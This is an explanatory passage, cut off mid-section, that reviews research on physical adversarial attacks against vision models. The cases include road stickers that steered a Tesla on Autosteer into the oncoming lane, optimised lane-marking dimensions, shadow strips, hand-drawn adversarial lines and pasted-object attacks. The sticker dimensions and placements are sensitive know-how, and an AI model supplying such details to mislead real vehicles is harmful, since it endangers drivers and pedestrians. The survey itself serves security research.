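Many newer studies of sign stickers still do not involve a car. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a patch that drivers would overlook. Drivers look at the digits or symbols in the middle of a sign, so the researchers confined the patch to a narrow band around the edge, which covered less than 10% of the image on average. A neural network generated colours and textures to match the sign, and nobody could draw such a patch by eye. This is almost the opposite of McAfee's approach, in which the tape altered the digit itself.

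Ji and colleagues printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The patches fooled the model they had been computed on in 78.3% of cases and three other models in 43% to 52%. The researchers had chosen the examples that transferred best in digital tests, so a typical patch would probably succeed less often. The patches also worked less often from farther away. At those distances, an A4 sheet looks about as large as a 60-centimetre sign seen from 1.4 to 4.3 metres, when a car has nearly passed it. A car with spatial memorisation would probably have read the sign long before then.

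*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has the same limitation, although it used a real 35 mph sign. The researchers covered about 19% of the sign with two horizontal paper bars, computed with RP2, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 after training with the paper's defence. The 16 cases come from only four photographs, and a car travelling at 35 mph covers 4.58 metres in about 0.3 seconds.

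## Small squares on the road that a car took for a lane, 2019

Misreading lane lines can be more dangerous than misreading a speed limit sign, because the car may steer into oncoming traffic. In 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, made a Tesla do this with a few small stickers on the road at an intersection. The lab's paper, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, describes two experiments on the car's lane detection. The team first tried to hide a real lane line from the car, and found this so difficult that they tried to make a false one appear instead.

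### What the team knew about the car

The car was a Tesla Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1. Its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane while the driver supervises. The researchers had already gained access to the computer that runs its driver assistance, so they could reverse-engineer the program that processes the camera images and watch it run.

The researchers traced most of the steps between the camera and the steering. One large neural network handles many tasks at once, including lane detection. It takes an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels and returns a grid of 640 by 416 numbers showing where the lane lines are. Other code filters out false detections, works out the course of the remaining lines and adds them to a virtual map of the surroundings. A controller then uses this map to steer the car.

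The researchers could replace the image going into the network and read the grid coming out, but they could not follow the calculation in between. They did not study the controller closely, because they expected changing the detected lanes to be enough to change the car's path.

This was black-box access with an unusually informative output. The grid shows how strongly the network responds to a marking, whereas a driver sees only whether a line appears on the display. The attacker needs this access to develop the markings but can then use them against another car without it.

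### Erasing a line

For the hiding attack, the team used optimisation algorithms to alter the pixels on and around the left-hand line in images from the car's camera. They ruled out blinding the camera or covering the line completely, since any detector would fail under those conditions. Heavy noise made the line disappear from the output, but lighter noise had almost no effect. Patches around the line also worked, so the researchers copied that arrangement onto a real road. The car's display then showed only the right-hand line.

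Tencent Keen Security Lab thought a driver would notice even the smallest change that worked. It concluded that the detector was robust and that an attacker would find it hard to hide a lane from a moving Tesla with unobtrusive markings. That conclusion depends on how good the search was, because a black-box search can miss a small change that would have worked.

The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many images of broken and partly covered lines, so it would still recognise a line when patches hid some of it. They could not check how it was trained because they had only the finished network.

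### Three squares

If the detector could recognise a lane line from a few visible fragments, it might also detect one where none existed. The researchers drew three tiny squares on the road in a camera image, and the network detected a lane with high confidence.

The researchers describe no optimisation for the squares, so this appears to be manual modification as ATLAS defines it, although most people with the same idea would have found it harder to check.

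The team then moved to a real intersection, where lane lines typically stop at one side and resume at the other. They placed small stickers in the gap, leading towards the oncoming lane. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right. By the middle of the intersection, it mistook the line that should have been on its left for its right-hand line, and it drove into the oncoming lane.

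The team does not report the sticker sizes, the car's speed, the number of runs or the success rate, so the experiment shows that a few stickers could cause this error, but not how reliably they did. The location probably helped, because the car had few real lines to follow in the middle of the intersection.

### Missed lanes and false lanes

The two experiments illustrate a trade-off that any detector faces. Suppose the detector gives each possible line a score s between 0 and 1 and accepts the line if s is at least some threshold τ. It can then make two kinds of error:

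miss rate = P(s < τ | real line),

false detection rate = P(s ≥ τ | no line).

Lowering the detection threshold τ reduces missed lanes but increases false detections. Training on damaged lines can have a similar effect even if τ stays the same, because a few bright fragments then receive a higher score.

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let M be the harm from missing a real line and F the harm from accepting a false one. If s is the probability that the line is real, rejecting it has an expected harm of sM, and accepting it has an expected harm of (1 − s)F. The detector should accept the line when

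s > F / (F + M).

If missing a lane is four times as harmful as detecting one that isn't there, the detector should report a lane when the probability of one is above 20%. A much stricter detector would repeatedly miss the lane on a road with worn paint.

On ordinary roads, three bright marks in a row usually belong to a worn line, so a high score is reasonable. The researchers deliberately put the marks where there was no line, so the probability learned from ordinary roads no longer applied.

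Raising the threshold would make the car miss more real lines, but extra information can reduce both missed and false lines. A faint line is probably real if it continues the car's lane, but not if it leads across the road into oncoming traffic. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, the car steered using only the lanes its camera detected. If it had also checked whether the false lane led into oncoming traffic, it could have ignored that lane.

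### Tesla's reply

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply with its findings. Tesla objected that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings. It called the result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Tesla replied similarly to another experiment, in which the team set off the windscreen wipers with a picture on a television.

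Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, largely agreed with Tesla. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, he described the stickers as a deliberate modification of the road, "more akin to a booby trap" than a software fault. Whoever places the stickers is to blame, as the comparison implies, but a carmaker can still make its cars harder to fool.

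Cars can also follow the wrong lines when nobody has tampered with the road. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X using Autosteer left its lane on a California motorway and entered the paved area between the main road and an exit. It hit a barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reported that the car had lost its lane lines and then tracked the lines on both sides of this area. Faded paint may have contributed, but The Almanac reported that federal investigators could not be sure. The crash shows that mistaking other lines for a lane is a real danger, but it does not show that small squares would turn up by accident, because these were full-sized painted lines.

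The same crash weakens Tesla's argument about the driver. The driver could have taken over but neither braked nor steered. In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the US transport safety board (NTSB) attributed the crash partly to the driver's distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It said Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver also contributed.

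In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to many cars, to test how much a driver's reaction time matters. They fed a steering error directly into the software instead of showing it a patch, so their figures assume that the attack has already fooled the lane detection. Without any safeguards, every run ended in an accident. A driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents, one who took 2.5 seconds prevented 48.3%, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. The simulated driver always reacted eventually, but a distracted person may not.

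Tesla was therefore right that an attentive driver makes such an attack less dangerous, but many accidents could still happen. Its argument also applies only to cars with a steering wheel and brake pedal. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with Cybercabs that have no conventional steering wheel or brake pedal.

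### Markings that an algorithm chose

In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked at Keen Security Lab, studied the same car model and software version. They called placing stickers by hand and testing each arrangement "very labor-intensive and error-prone", because a person can shape and place stickers in endless ways. They had an algorithm search for the best markings instead.

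They described a marking with eight numbers: its length, width, distance ahead of the car, distance to the side, angle and brightness, plus the number of marks and the spacing between them. From these, a program could draw the marking in a camera image with the correct perspective, and a person could later reproduce it on the road. Each marking x received the score

S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_mark(x).

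V_lane is the network's total confidence over the pixels of the false line, and V_mark is the total brightness the marking adds to the pixels it covers. A high score means that a small or faint marking produces a strong false line.

The researchers compared five search methods that need no gradients. The most effective was particle swarm optimisation, which tests a group of candidates at once and repeatedly moves each one towards the best values that it and the rest of the group have found. For a single straight mark, the search produced these results in five scenes:

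| Ground | Width | Length | Added brightness (out of 255) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and bright | 1 cm | 117 cm | 12 | 579 |
| Clean and bright, with distracting objects | 5 cm | 59 cm | 28 | 177 |
| Clean and dark, with distracting objects | 3 cm | 72 cm | 12 | 315 |
| Clean and dark | 1 cm | 133 cm | 7 | 563 |
| Dirty and bright, with distracting objects | 1 cm | 83 cm | 25 | 108 |

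The best marks were long and narrow in every scene, so squares were probably not the most efficient shape, but using several marks in a row made little difference. On the left side of the road, three marks scored an average of 457 across the angles tested, and a single mark scored 439. These results support the team's earlier guess that a few fragments could pass for a line, although Jing and colleagues did not score the original squares.

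The score does not measure whether a driver would notice the marking. The researchers judged the markings hard to see but did not test this with drivers. On the road, they could not control the brightness precisely and used white stickers, which stood out more than the faint marks in the images. The road tests therefore support the choice of shape better than the claim that the optimal marking is nearly invisible.

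A white strip 1.5 metres long and one centimetre wide made the car detect a false line as it approached from 15 metres away to 3 metres away. Two shorter strips also worked, and the tests succeeded in both bright and dark conditions. The researchers then placed markings at a crossroads and let the car drive through with Autosteer on, at an average of more than 40 km/h. It swerved 5.1 metres to the side and continued in the oncoming lane. They describe one drive and give no success rate.

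Jing and colleagues argued that a driver would have no time to react. They calculated that the car deviated by 5.1 metres in 0.918 seconds, whereas drivers typically need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to respond to something unexpected. But they based this on the car's forward speed, and 5.1 metres is how far it moved sideways. Suppose instead that the car accelerates sideways at a = 3 m/s² for half the distance d and slows down at the same rate for the other half. The swerve then takes

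t = 2√(d / a) = 2√(5.1 / 3) ≈ 2.6 seconds.

A driver who noticed the swerve as it began and reacted 1.3 seconds later would take over when the car was about halfway across. This supports Tesla's argument better than the researchers' figure does, but it still leaves little time for a distracted driver to react. Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the markings could change the car's behaviour, repeated that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan for a fix.

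The search made the markings narrower and adapted them to different roads, but it exploited a weakness that the team had already found by reasoning about the failed hiding attack.

Jing and colleagues suggest rejecting lines that are far narrower than real ones as one defence. This should cause few extra misses, since road crews do not paint lines one centimetre wide, but the attacker could respond with wider marks that drivers are more likely to notice.

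### Lane attacks on newer systems

More recent work uses light instead of stickers. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a roadside canopy with two long slots. Sunlight through the slots casts bright strips that resemble lane lines. A Honda Civic running OpenPilot on an add-on device followed the strips out of its lane and hit cardboard barriers. The researchers describe one such drive, which took place on private ground in a marked lane 1.6 metres wide, narrower than the car.

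In simulations, a single false line never misled the car, because the car followed the genuine lines or the kerb instead. A convincing lane required two parallel strips. Software that tracked lines over several frames rejected 58.5% to 68% of the false lines, so a car can resist many of these errors without a better detector.

Some newer systems use several cameras to map the whole road rather than only finding lane lines. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that these models tend to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images. Even without an attack, one model mapped 60 out of 100 asymmetric scenes, such as forks, as symmetric. By placing a flashlight or a computed patch beside the road, the researchers could make a turn disappear from the map. As with the worn lines, the attacks exploit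 an assumption that is usually right. On recorded data, they made up to 44% of the targeted routes unreachable, and they also produced false maps on a test vehicle in five places. *TwinIR* (2026) reports that attacks on one road edge can fail because the other edge preserves the road's shape on the map.

Other systems plan a path directly from camera images. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against such planners on recorded drives. In one recording, the collision rate of two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but none of the planners left the road or drove the wrong way. *Beyond Crash* (2026) displayed changing patches on a car ahead to lead the victim car to the attacker's chosen destination, and succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes.

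The road tests by Lou and colleagues and those with the canopy used a research vehicle and an add-on device, not a carmaker's own system. They don't show whether a few squares or a thin white strip would still mislead a new Tesla.

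## Lines that people copy with a pen or tape

Jing and colleagues used an algorithm to choose road markings simple enough for a person to reproduce. But nobody copies a design exactly, and a computed change may stop working if a line is slightly out of place. Two studies from 2023 measured how often such changes still work after people copy them. In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, Khachaturov and colleagues asked people to copy computed lines onto printed pictures with a marker pen. In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui asked people to copy computed curves on a screen, then studied the curves for clues about what the classifier relied on.

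Researchers already knew that a few lines could fool a classifier. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) found such lines with an evolutionary search, which keeps varying the most successful candidates. Two straight lines fooled a classifier on 60% of the pictures tested from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and more lines or curved ones worked better. *Adversarial Scratches* (2022) used curves defined by three points. In both studies a computer drew the lines into the image exactly where the algorithm had placed them.

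### How the program chooses the lines

A straight line is defined by two endpoints with two coordinates each, so an attack that draws nine lines can adjust only 36 numbers, far fewer than one that adjusts every pixel. Khachaturov and colleagues' program generates lines, moves their endpoints to make the model's original answer less likely, and removes some so that a person has only a few to copy.

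The program needs gradients to calculate which way to move an endpoint. Ordinary drawing software makes each pixel either part of the line or not, so a tiny shift in the line usually changes no pixels, and the gradient is zero. The researchers used differentiable rendering, in which each pixel's darkness changes smoothly as the line moves. The program can then calculate how moving each endpoint would affect the model's answer. This requires white-box access to the model.

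Lines chosen this way may work only if someone draws them perfectly, so the researchers also wrote a version that tolerates errors. In simplified form, let L be a set of lines and p(L) the probability that the model still gives its original answer once they are on the picture. The basic version looks for lines that make p(L) small. The tolerant version makes many imperfect copies of the lines, d₁(L) to d_K(L), by shifting them slightly at random and erasing parts of them, and looks for lines that make the average

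[p(d₁(L)) + p(d₂(L)) + … + p(d_K(L))] / K

small. This is a form of expectation over transformation, a common way to make computed changes survive physical conditions.

The imperfect copies imitate errors that people make when they draw. In *Drawing Accuracy, Quality and Expertise*, Carson compared drawings with a photograph of the same scene and measured errors in the orientation, proportions, scale and position of shapes. Experts did better than novices on all four. Moving both ends of a straight line together changes its position, and moving them separately changes its angle and length.

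### Results on screen

Khachaturov and colleagues first tested the lines digitally on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a small classifier from the YOLOv8 family. The last column shows what would happen if each line had its own independent 15.2% chance of changing the prediction:

| Lines | Predictions changed | If lines acted independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| 4 | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 81.8% | 77.3% |

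The measured results are close to the last column, so adding lines worked much like having more attempts. The comparison is rough because some pictures are easier to disrupt than others. The measured figures are slightly higher, so some lines may have worked only in combination.

Untargeted attacks are relatively easy on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are alike, and mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as a changed prediction. Nara and Matsui therefore used a dataset with 101 classes instead.

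Targeted attacks were much less successful. In these attacks, the lines must raise the score of one chosen class above those of all 999 others, and a few black lines apparently give the program too few options to do this reliably. Someone could use the lines to stop a model from recognising an object, but would have little control over which label it gave instead.

### Copying onto paper

Four participants drew on 320 printed collages with a marker pen, using the digital versions as guides. The lines changed the model's prediction in 77.8% of cases when the program had used the error-tolerant method, and in 46.2% when it had not.

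These rates come from far fewer than 320 drawings, because the researchers filtered the results. Some filtering is reasonable, since a print that the model misreads before anyone draws on it can't be used to test the lines. But the remaining samples were small. The published percentages are consistent with 21 successes out of 27 with the tolerant method and 18 out of 39 without it. On those counts, the true rates could plausibly be 59% to 89% with the method and 32% to 61% without it. Chance would rarely produce such a wide gap, so the tolerant method probably helps, but how much is uncertain. With only four participants, one person's steady or careless hand could also have affected the results considerably.

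Designs with three to seven lines worked better on paper than those with eight to twelve, the opposite of the trend on screen. The evidence for this is weaker. With the tolerant method, the percentages fit eight successes out of eight for the designs with fewer lines and 13 out of 19 for the others. If the number of lines made no difference, all six failures would still fall in the larger group about 9% of the time.

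The researchers also marked a paper cup with tape, and the classifier misclassified it. The lines can therefore work on a curved, three-dimensional object, but a test on one cup is not enough to estimate how often they would.

### Why more lines can hurt

Each line added to a design is another chance to change the model's answer. A computer places every line accurately, but a person copying the design by hand may misplace any of them, so each added line is also another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a design works only if every line is close enough to its intended place, and a person manages this 95% of the time for each line. A copy of a five-line design would then work 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, and a copy of a ten-line design 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Real designs can probably tolerate a misplaced line or two, so their success rate would fall more slowly as lines are added.

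When someone tests a design on screen before copying it by hand, adding lines after the digital version works can't improve it and only makes it harder to copy. The best design for a person to copy is therefore the one with the fewest lines that still works, ideally with some margin for error.

Research on drawing suggests that finding the right place for a line is harder than drawing it. In *Artists’ Drawing Strategies Serve to Overcome Visual Processing Limitations*, Hertzmann and Fan (2026) argue that people copy badly because they see detail only near the centre of their vision and remember little of it when they look away. The paper cites experiments in which memory for position became distorted within 50 milliseconds of an image disappearing. Someone copying a design has to look back and forth between the original and the copy, and loses some accuracy each time. Hertzmann and Fan also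 cite evidence that novices can easily trace accurately, which suggests that hand control is not the main problem.

*Segmentation and accuracy in copying and drawing* (Tchalenko, 2009) recorded 16 people copying a line drawing of a standing figure. All the beginners made marked errors in overall scale, proportion and shape. The experts copied accurately by dividing the drawing into simple lines and copying them one at a time. Khachaturov and colleagues' designs already consist of separate straight lines, so the copyist can skip the dividing step but still has to judge where each line goes.

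Khachaturov and colleagues cite a much more encouraging figure, that 75% of the lines people draw are within one millimetre of each other. It comes from *Where Do People Draw Lines?*, by Cole, Golovinskiy and colleagues, which examined which features of an object artists choose to draw. The 29 participants, mostly art students, first sketched each object freehand, then redrew their lines over a faint print of it. The researchers measured only these second drawings and discarded 38 of the 208 because the tracing was careless. The figure therefore shows how closely trained people agree when they trace. Freehand copies by untrained people are probably less accurate.

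If someone prints a 224-pixel-wide picture 10 centimetres wide, one millimetre covers about 2.2 pixels. A thin line that is one millimetre out of place may therefore miss the intended pixels entirely.

### The missing test with random lines

Khachaturov and colleagues report no test with randomly placed lines. Black lines hide parts of an object and add strong edges wherever they fall, so even random ones would presumably change some of a small classifier's answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the 54.8% result with four lines came from choosing good positions. McAfee's team did run this kind of test with its stickers.

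In the user study, the tolerant and basic methods differed in how well they worked on paper. This suggests that the choice of lines matters, since the two methods should have had similar success if any set of black lines worked equally well. The study does not show how well random lines would do.

*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) shows how useful such a control can be. In the study, an algorithm designed make-up to stop a face-recognition camera system from identifying the wearer. The system recognised participants in 47.57% of video frames without make-up, 33.73% with random natural-looking make-up and 1.22% with the computed design. Random make-up therefore produced about 30% of the total drop. For one woman it produced more than half, reducing recognition from 31.33% to 11.63% of frames, while the computed design reduced it to zero. The algorithm clearly mattered,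 but comparing its design only with a bare face would have overstated its effect.

### Doodles that reveal what a classifier relies on

Nara and Matsui used Bézier curves, smooth curves whose shape depends on a few control points. Each curve had four control points with two coordinates each, so a doodle of three curves took 24 numbers to describe. Their program also used gradients and differentiable rendering, but in two stages. It first adjusted the curves until the classifier gave a wrong answer, then shrank the doodle as much as it could while keeping the answer wrong. When it did both at once, it often failed to fool the classifier.

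To allow for copying errors, the program randomly distorted the doodle during the search and accepted a design only if the classifier misclassified all ten distorted versions. Each distortion applied to the whole doodle at once, whereas a person may draw one curve too far left and the next too far right. People's copies still fooled the classifier more often with this step than without it.

The researchers tested two classifiers, each on 400 pictures that it had recognised correctly. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small local patterns. The other was ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which divides the picture into squares and compares them with one another. Twenty people aged 32 to 68 then copied the successful doodles onto the pictures in image-editing programs, most often Microsoft Paint.

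| Classifier | Curves | Successes drawn by computer | Successes copied by people | Share that survived copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 | 77% |

These samples are much larger than the marker study's, and they confirm that most computed designs can still work after ordinary people copy them. However, the copied three-curve doodles fooled ResNet-50 on only 52% of all 400 pictures and ViT-B/32 on only 33%, because the program often found no doodle that worked.

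Designs with three curves survived copying at least as well as designs with one, so extra strokes do not always make a design more fragile. This does not necessarily contradict the marker study, where the problem appeared with eight or more lines. People also drew these curves on a screen, where they could undo a bad stroke, and the drawings went to the classifier without being printed or photographed. Nara and Matsui did not test the doodles on physical objects.

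Nara and Matsui also looked for rules that a person could put into words. Three small circles on a picture of a helicopter made ResNet-50 label it an aeroplane. One curve across a leopard's body changed the label to "mayfly", and one line on a wrench changed it to "umbrella". The researchers then fooled the classifier again by drawing similar marks on other pictures of helicopters, leopards and wrenches, without computing new designs.

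Someone who knows such a rule can make the change entirely by hand, without running the program. But Nara and Matsui show only selected examples and don't report how often each rule failed. The rules also predict errors without explaining them. A person can see why tape might make a model classify a 3 as an 8, but not why a line across a leopard's body would make it classify the leopard as a mayfly.

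The researchers used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to a classifier's answer, to suggest why some doodles worked. In one example, ResNet-50 had recognised a crab mainly from the lower left of its body. The doodle covered this area, and the classifier then relied on one of the crab's legs, which looked like an ant's, and answered "ant". A person's copy had the same effect. In many cases where copying failed, Grad-CAM highlighted a very different area from the one it had highlighted for the computer's version, apparently because a small drawing error had made the classifier rely on another part of the picture.

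Doodles designed for one model rarely fooled another. Copies of doodles designed for ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/32 in at most 27% of cases, and copies of those designed for ViT-B/32 fooled ResNet-50 in at most 20%. An attacker would therefore need the target model, or a close copy, to make good use of the method. Designing a doodle also took about 30 minutes on a data-centre graphics chip. Nara and Matsui also acknowledge that some doodles spoil the picture so badly that its meaning is lost, which makes the classifier's error less surprising.

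### Evidence on newer models

Khachaturov's doctoral thesis, *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security* (2025), says that simple markers made by people can fool "state-of-the-art image classifiers". The 2023 experiments support a narrower claim, since they used a small version of YOLOv8.

The closest physical test on recent models, in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), used triangular patches of light instead of ink. The patches strongly affected models that process pictures and text together, in both edited images and physical tests. This is evidence that simple shapes can still disrupt newer models, though nobody had to copy the shapes by hand.

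The black and white rectangles that Etim and Szefer tested in 2025 are closer to handmade changes, but the tests used only edited images and a small sign classifier. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the marker or doodle experiments on models from 2025 or 2026.

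## Pasted pictures chosen by looking inside a network

Nara and Matsui computed hundreds of doodles before they picked out a few rules, such as adding three small circles to make a model classify a helicopter as an aeroplane. A person can also look for such rules inside the network, by finding out which visual features it has learned and which answers those features support. The person then pastes an ordinary picture containing a useful feature into another picture, which researchers call a copy-and-paste attack. Finding the feature requires a computer and white-box access, but no algorithm adjusts the pasted picture.

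### A map of learned features

An image classifier processes a picture in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, that shows how strongly it responds to part of the picture. Neurons usually act in combination, so studying them one at a time can mislead. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps the combinations that occur in practice in InceptionV1, which won ImageNet's classification contest in 2014.

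The researchers ran a million ImageNet pictures through the network and recorded one layer's activations, a list of numbers, at a random position in each picture. A program arranged the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together, then divided the map into a grid and averaged the lists in each cell. For each cell, an optimisation algorithm generated a picture that would produce roughly those average activations. Together, the generated pictures form an atlas that a person can browse. In one layer's atlas, animal heads fill one corner, and fruit sorted by colour fills another area.

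The atlas also shows which answers each feature supports. If h is a list of activations and s_c is the network's score for class c, the influence of h on that class is approximately

h · ∇s_c,

where ∇s_c holds the rate at which the score changes as each activation rises. To compare two classes, the researchers placed the features that favour one class on the left and those that favour the other on the right. A person can then look at the features on one side and think of an everyday object that resembles them.

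### From red stitching to a shark

In the comparison between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one feature on the shark side seemed to respond to both a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. This suggested that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale might shift the network's answer towards shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the answer became "baseball".

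Some invented scores show why the size matters. Suppose a ball of size k lowers the whale's score by k because it covers part of the picture, raises the shark's score by k through the shared feature, and raises the baseball's score by 3k:

| Size of ball (k) | Grey whale (10 − k) | Great white shark (9 + k) | Baseball (2 + 3k) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 2 | Grey whale |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 5 | Great white shark |
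| 3 | 7 | 12 | 11 | Great white shark |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 14 | Baseball |

With these scores, the attack works only for sizes between 0.5 and 3.5. The attacker can use the atlas to choose a candidate object to paste, but still has to find the right size by trial and error.

The baseball works because two unrelated things look alike to the network. Adding noodles, which exploits a different weakness, made the network more likely to call a frying pan a wok. The researchers suspected that the training photographs showed more woks than frying pans with noodles. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that noodles in the corner of the picture fooled the network 45% of the time.

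Carter and colleagues also tested ten sample patches on 1,000 training pictures of the class under attack. The patches produced the intended label in about two in five pictures. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the best size for each picture, this rose to about one in two. If each corner had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of the four would have worked 87% of the time. The much smaller rise suggests that some pictures are easy to disrupt and others are hard to disrupt wherever the patch goes.

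The researchers compared each patch with a square of random noise to check that it did more than cover the original object. They acknowledged that computed patches work far more reliably, that many pairs of classes yield no useful object, and that they had tested only one network.

### Neurons described by logical formulas

A person has to interpret an atlas by eye. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead used a program to describe each neuron with concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. One neuron, for example, responded to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

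They studied 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, which they used to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. They also had a collection of pictures in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,105 concepts. For each neuron, the program took the regions that produced its strongest 0.5% of responses and compared them with the regions that matched a formula:

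overlap = area in both sets / area in either set.

An overlap of 1 would mean that the formula described the neuron's strong responses perfectly. There are more than 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten concepts, so the program built formulas gradually, keeping the best ten at each step. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), which adapts the method, also limits the length of formulas because testing every combination would take too much computation.

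Descriptions with a single concept had an average overlap of 0.059, and those with up to ten concepts reached 0.099, so even the longer descriptions left most of a typical neuron's behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, which makes them useful to an attacker.

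One neuron that supported the answer "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, and the network called it a clean room. Three other networks trained on the same scenes did not make this mistake. Another neuron, which responded to water that isn't blue, supported "swimming hole". Turning the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" on several of the networks, which suggests that they had all learned the same bias from their training pictures. An attacker who can inspect only a surrogate model would want a shared bias, because a quirk of the surrogate is unlikely to transfer to the target.

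Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted pictures. The igloo was quite reliable unless it was too small, but an attack that changed the prediction from street to fire escape was less reliable. These selected examples don't show how often a formula leads to a working patch.

The method also works on text. Mu and Andreas examined a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, and found a neuron that linked the word "nobody" to contradiction. The network classified "the ladies are cooking" as following from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When the researchers changed the wording to "nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network classified it as a contradiction, although the women could still be the only ones cooking. The attack resembles the spammers' added words, but the researchers found their word by examining the network instead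 of sending test messages.

### Computed patches as clues

Ordinary computed patches often look like coloured noise and give a person few ideas. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made patches that were easier to interpret by adjusting the internal numbers of an image generator instead of individual pixels. The resulting patches contained shapes that resembled real objects. They optimised each patch to fool the network on many pictures and, in most versions, at many positions.

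The algorithm produced patches full of coloured circles to make a ResNet-50 network label bees as flies. The researchers guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect. The network labelled one picture of a bee correctly with 55% confidence. After they pasted in a traffic light, it labelled the picture as a fly with 97% confidence.

For most pairs of classes, they tried no more than ten natural pictures, so they did not need a huge search to succeed. But they illustrated each attack with the six pictures, out of 50, in which it worked best, so the bee example shows how strong the effect can be but not how often it occurs.

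Casper and colleagues also ran a physical test, but with computed patches. They generated 100, printed the ten that worked best digitally, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a pair of sunglasses. Across the 90 photographs, the network's average confidence in the intended wrong answer was 31%, though it varied widely between photographs. On average, the patches kept more than half of their digital effect. This shows that computed patches can still affect the network after being printed and photographed, but it doesn't show that a real traffic light beside a bee would fool it.

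Casper and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people have pasted other images into pornographic pictures to evade content filters. These edits are made on screen, so the attacker does not have to worry about printing or lighting.

### An automatic search for ordinary pictures

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) replaced the person's guess with a program called SNAFUE. It starts with computed patches of the same kind and looks for natural pictures that produce similar activations.

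The program compared ten computed patches with 265,457 natural pictures, using activations from near the end of a ResNet-18 network. It kept the 300 closest matches, leaving out any that the network already associated with the intended wrong answer. It then pasted each one at random positions into 50 pictures of the class under attack and selected the ten that most increased confidence in the wrong answer. The program chose the patches but did not alter their contents.

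SNAFUE found working patches for all nine copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet networks that the researchers knew of, including three from the atlas. It also found new attacks that are easy to describe. Pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope made the network label it a carton, and pasting a young child into a picture of a tandem bicycle made the network label it a tricycle. Some attacks were stranger, such as using red cars to get the label "fiddler crab".

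The researchers then attacked each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, targeting the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 patches selected, 6.9% worked at least half the time. Among the best patches for each of the 5,000 pairs of classes, 963 (19.3%) did.

As a control, the researchers cut patches from the middle of pictures of the target class and screened them in the same way. Of these patches, 10.4% worked at least half the time, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's. This is unsurprising, since the control patches show part of the target class itself. Some of SNAFUE's patches had the same advantage. For instance, it made hippopotamuses look like Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants.

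For all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch worked on at least one picture. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the program tried ten patches on each of 50 pictures for every pair. Even if each of those 500 attempts had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would work 99.3% of the time.

Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. The researchers tried to make the network label ten types of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, because a car that misread clothing might fail to recognise a pedestrian. Only one of the 1,000 patches worked at least half the time.

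### Whether people can read the clues

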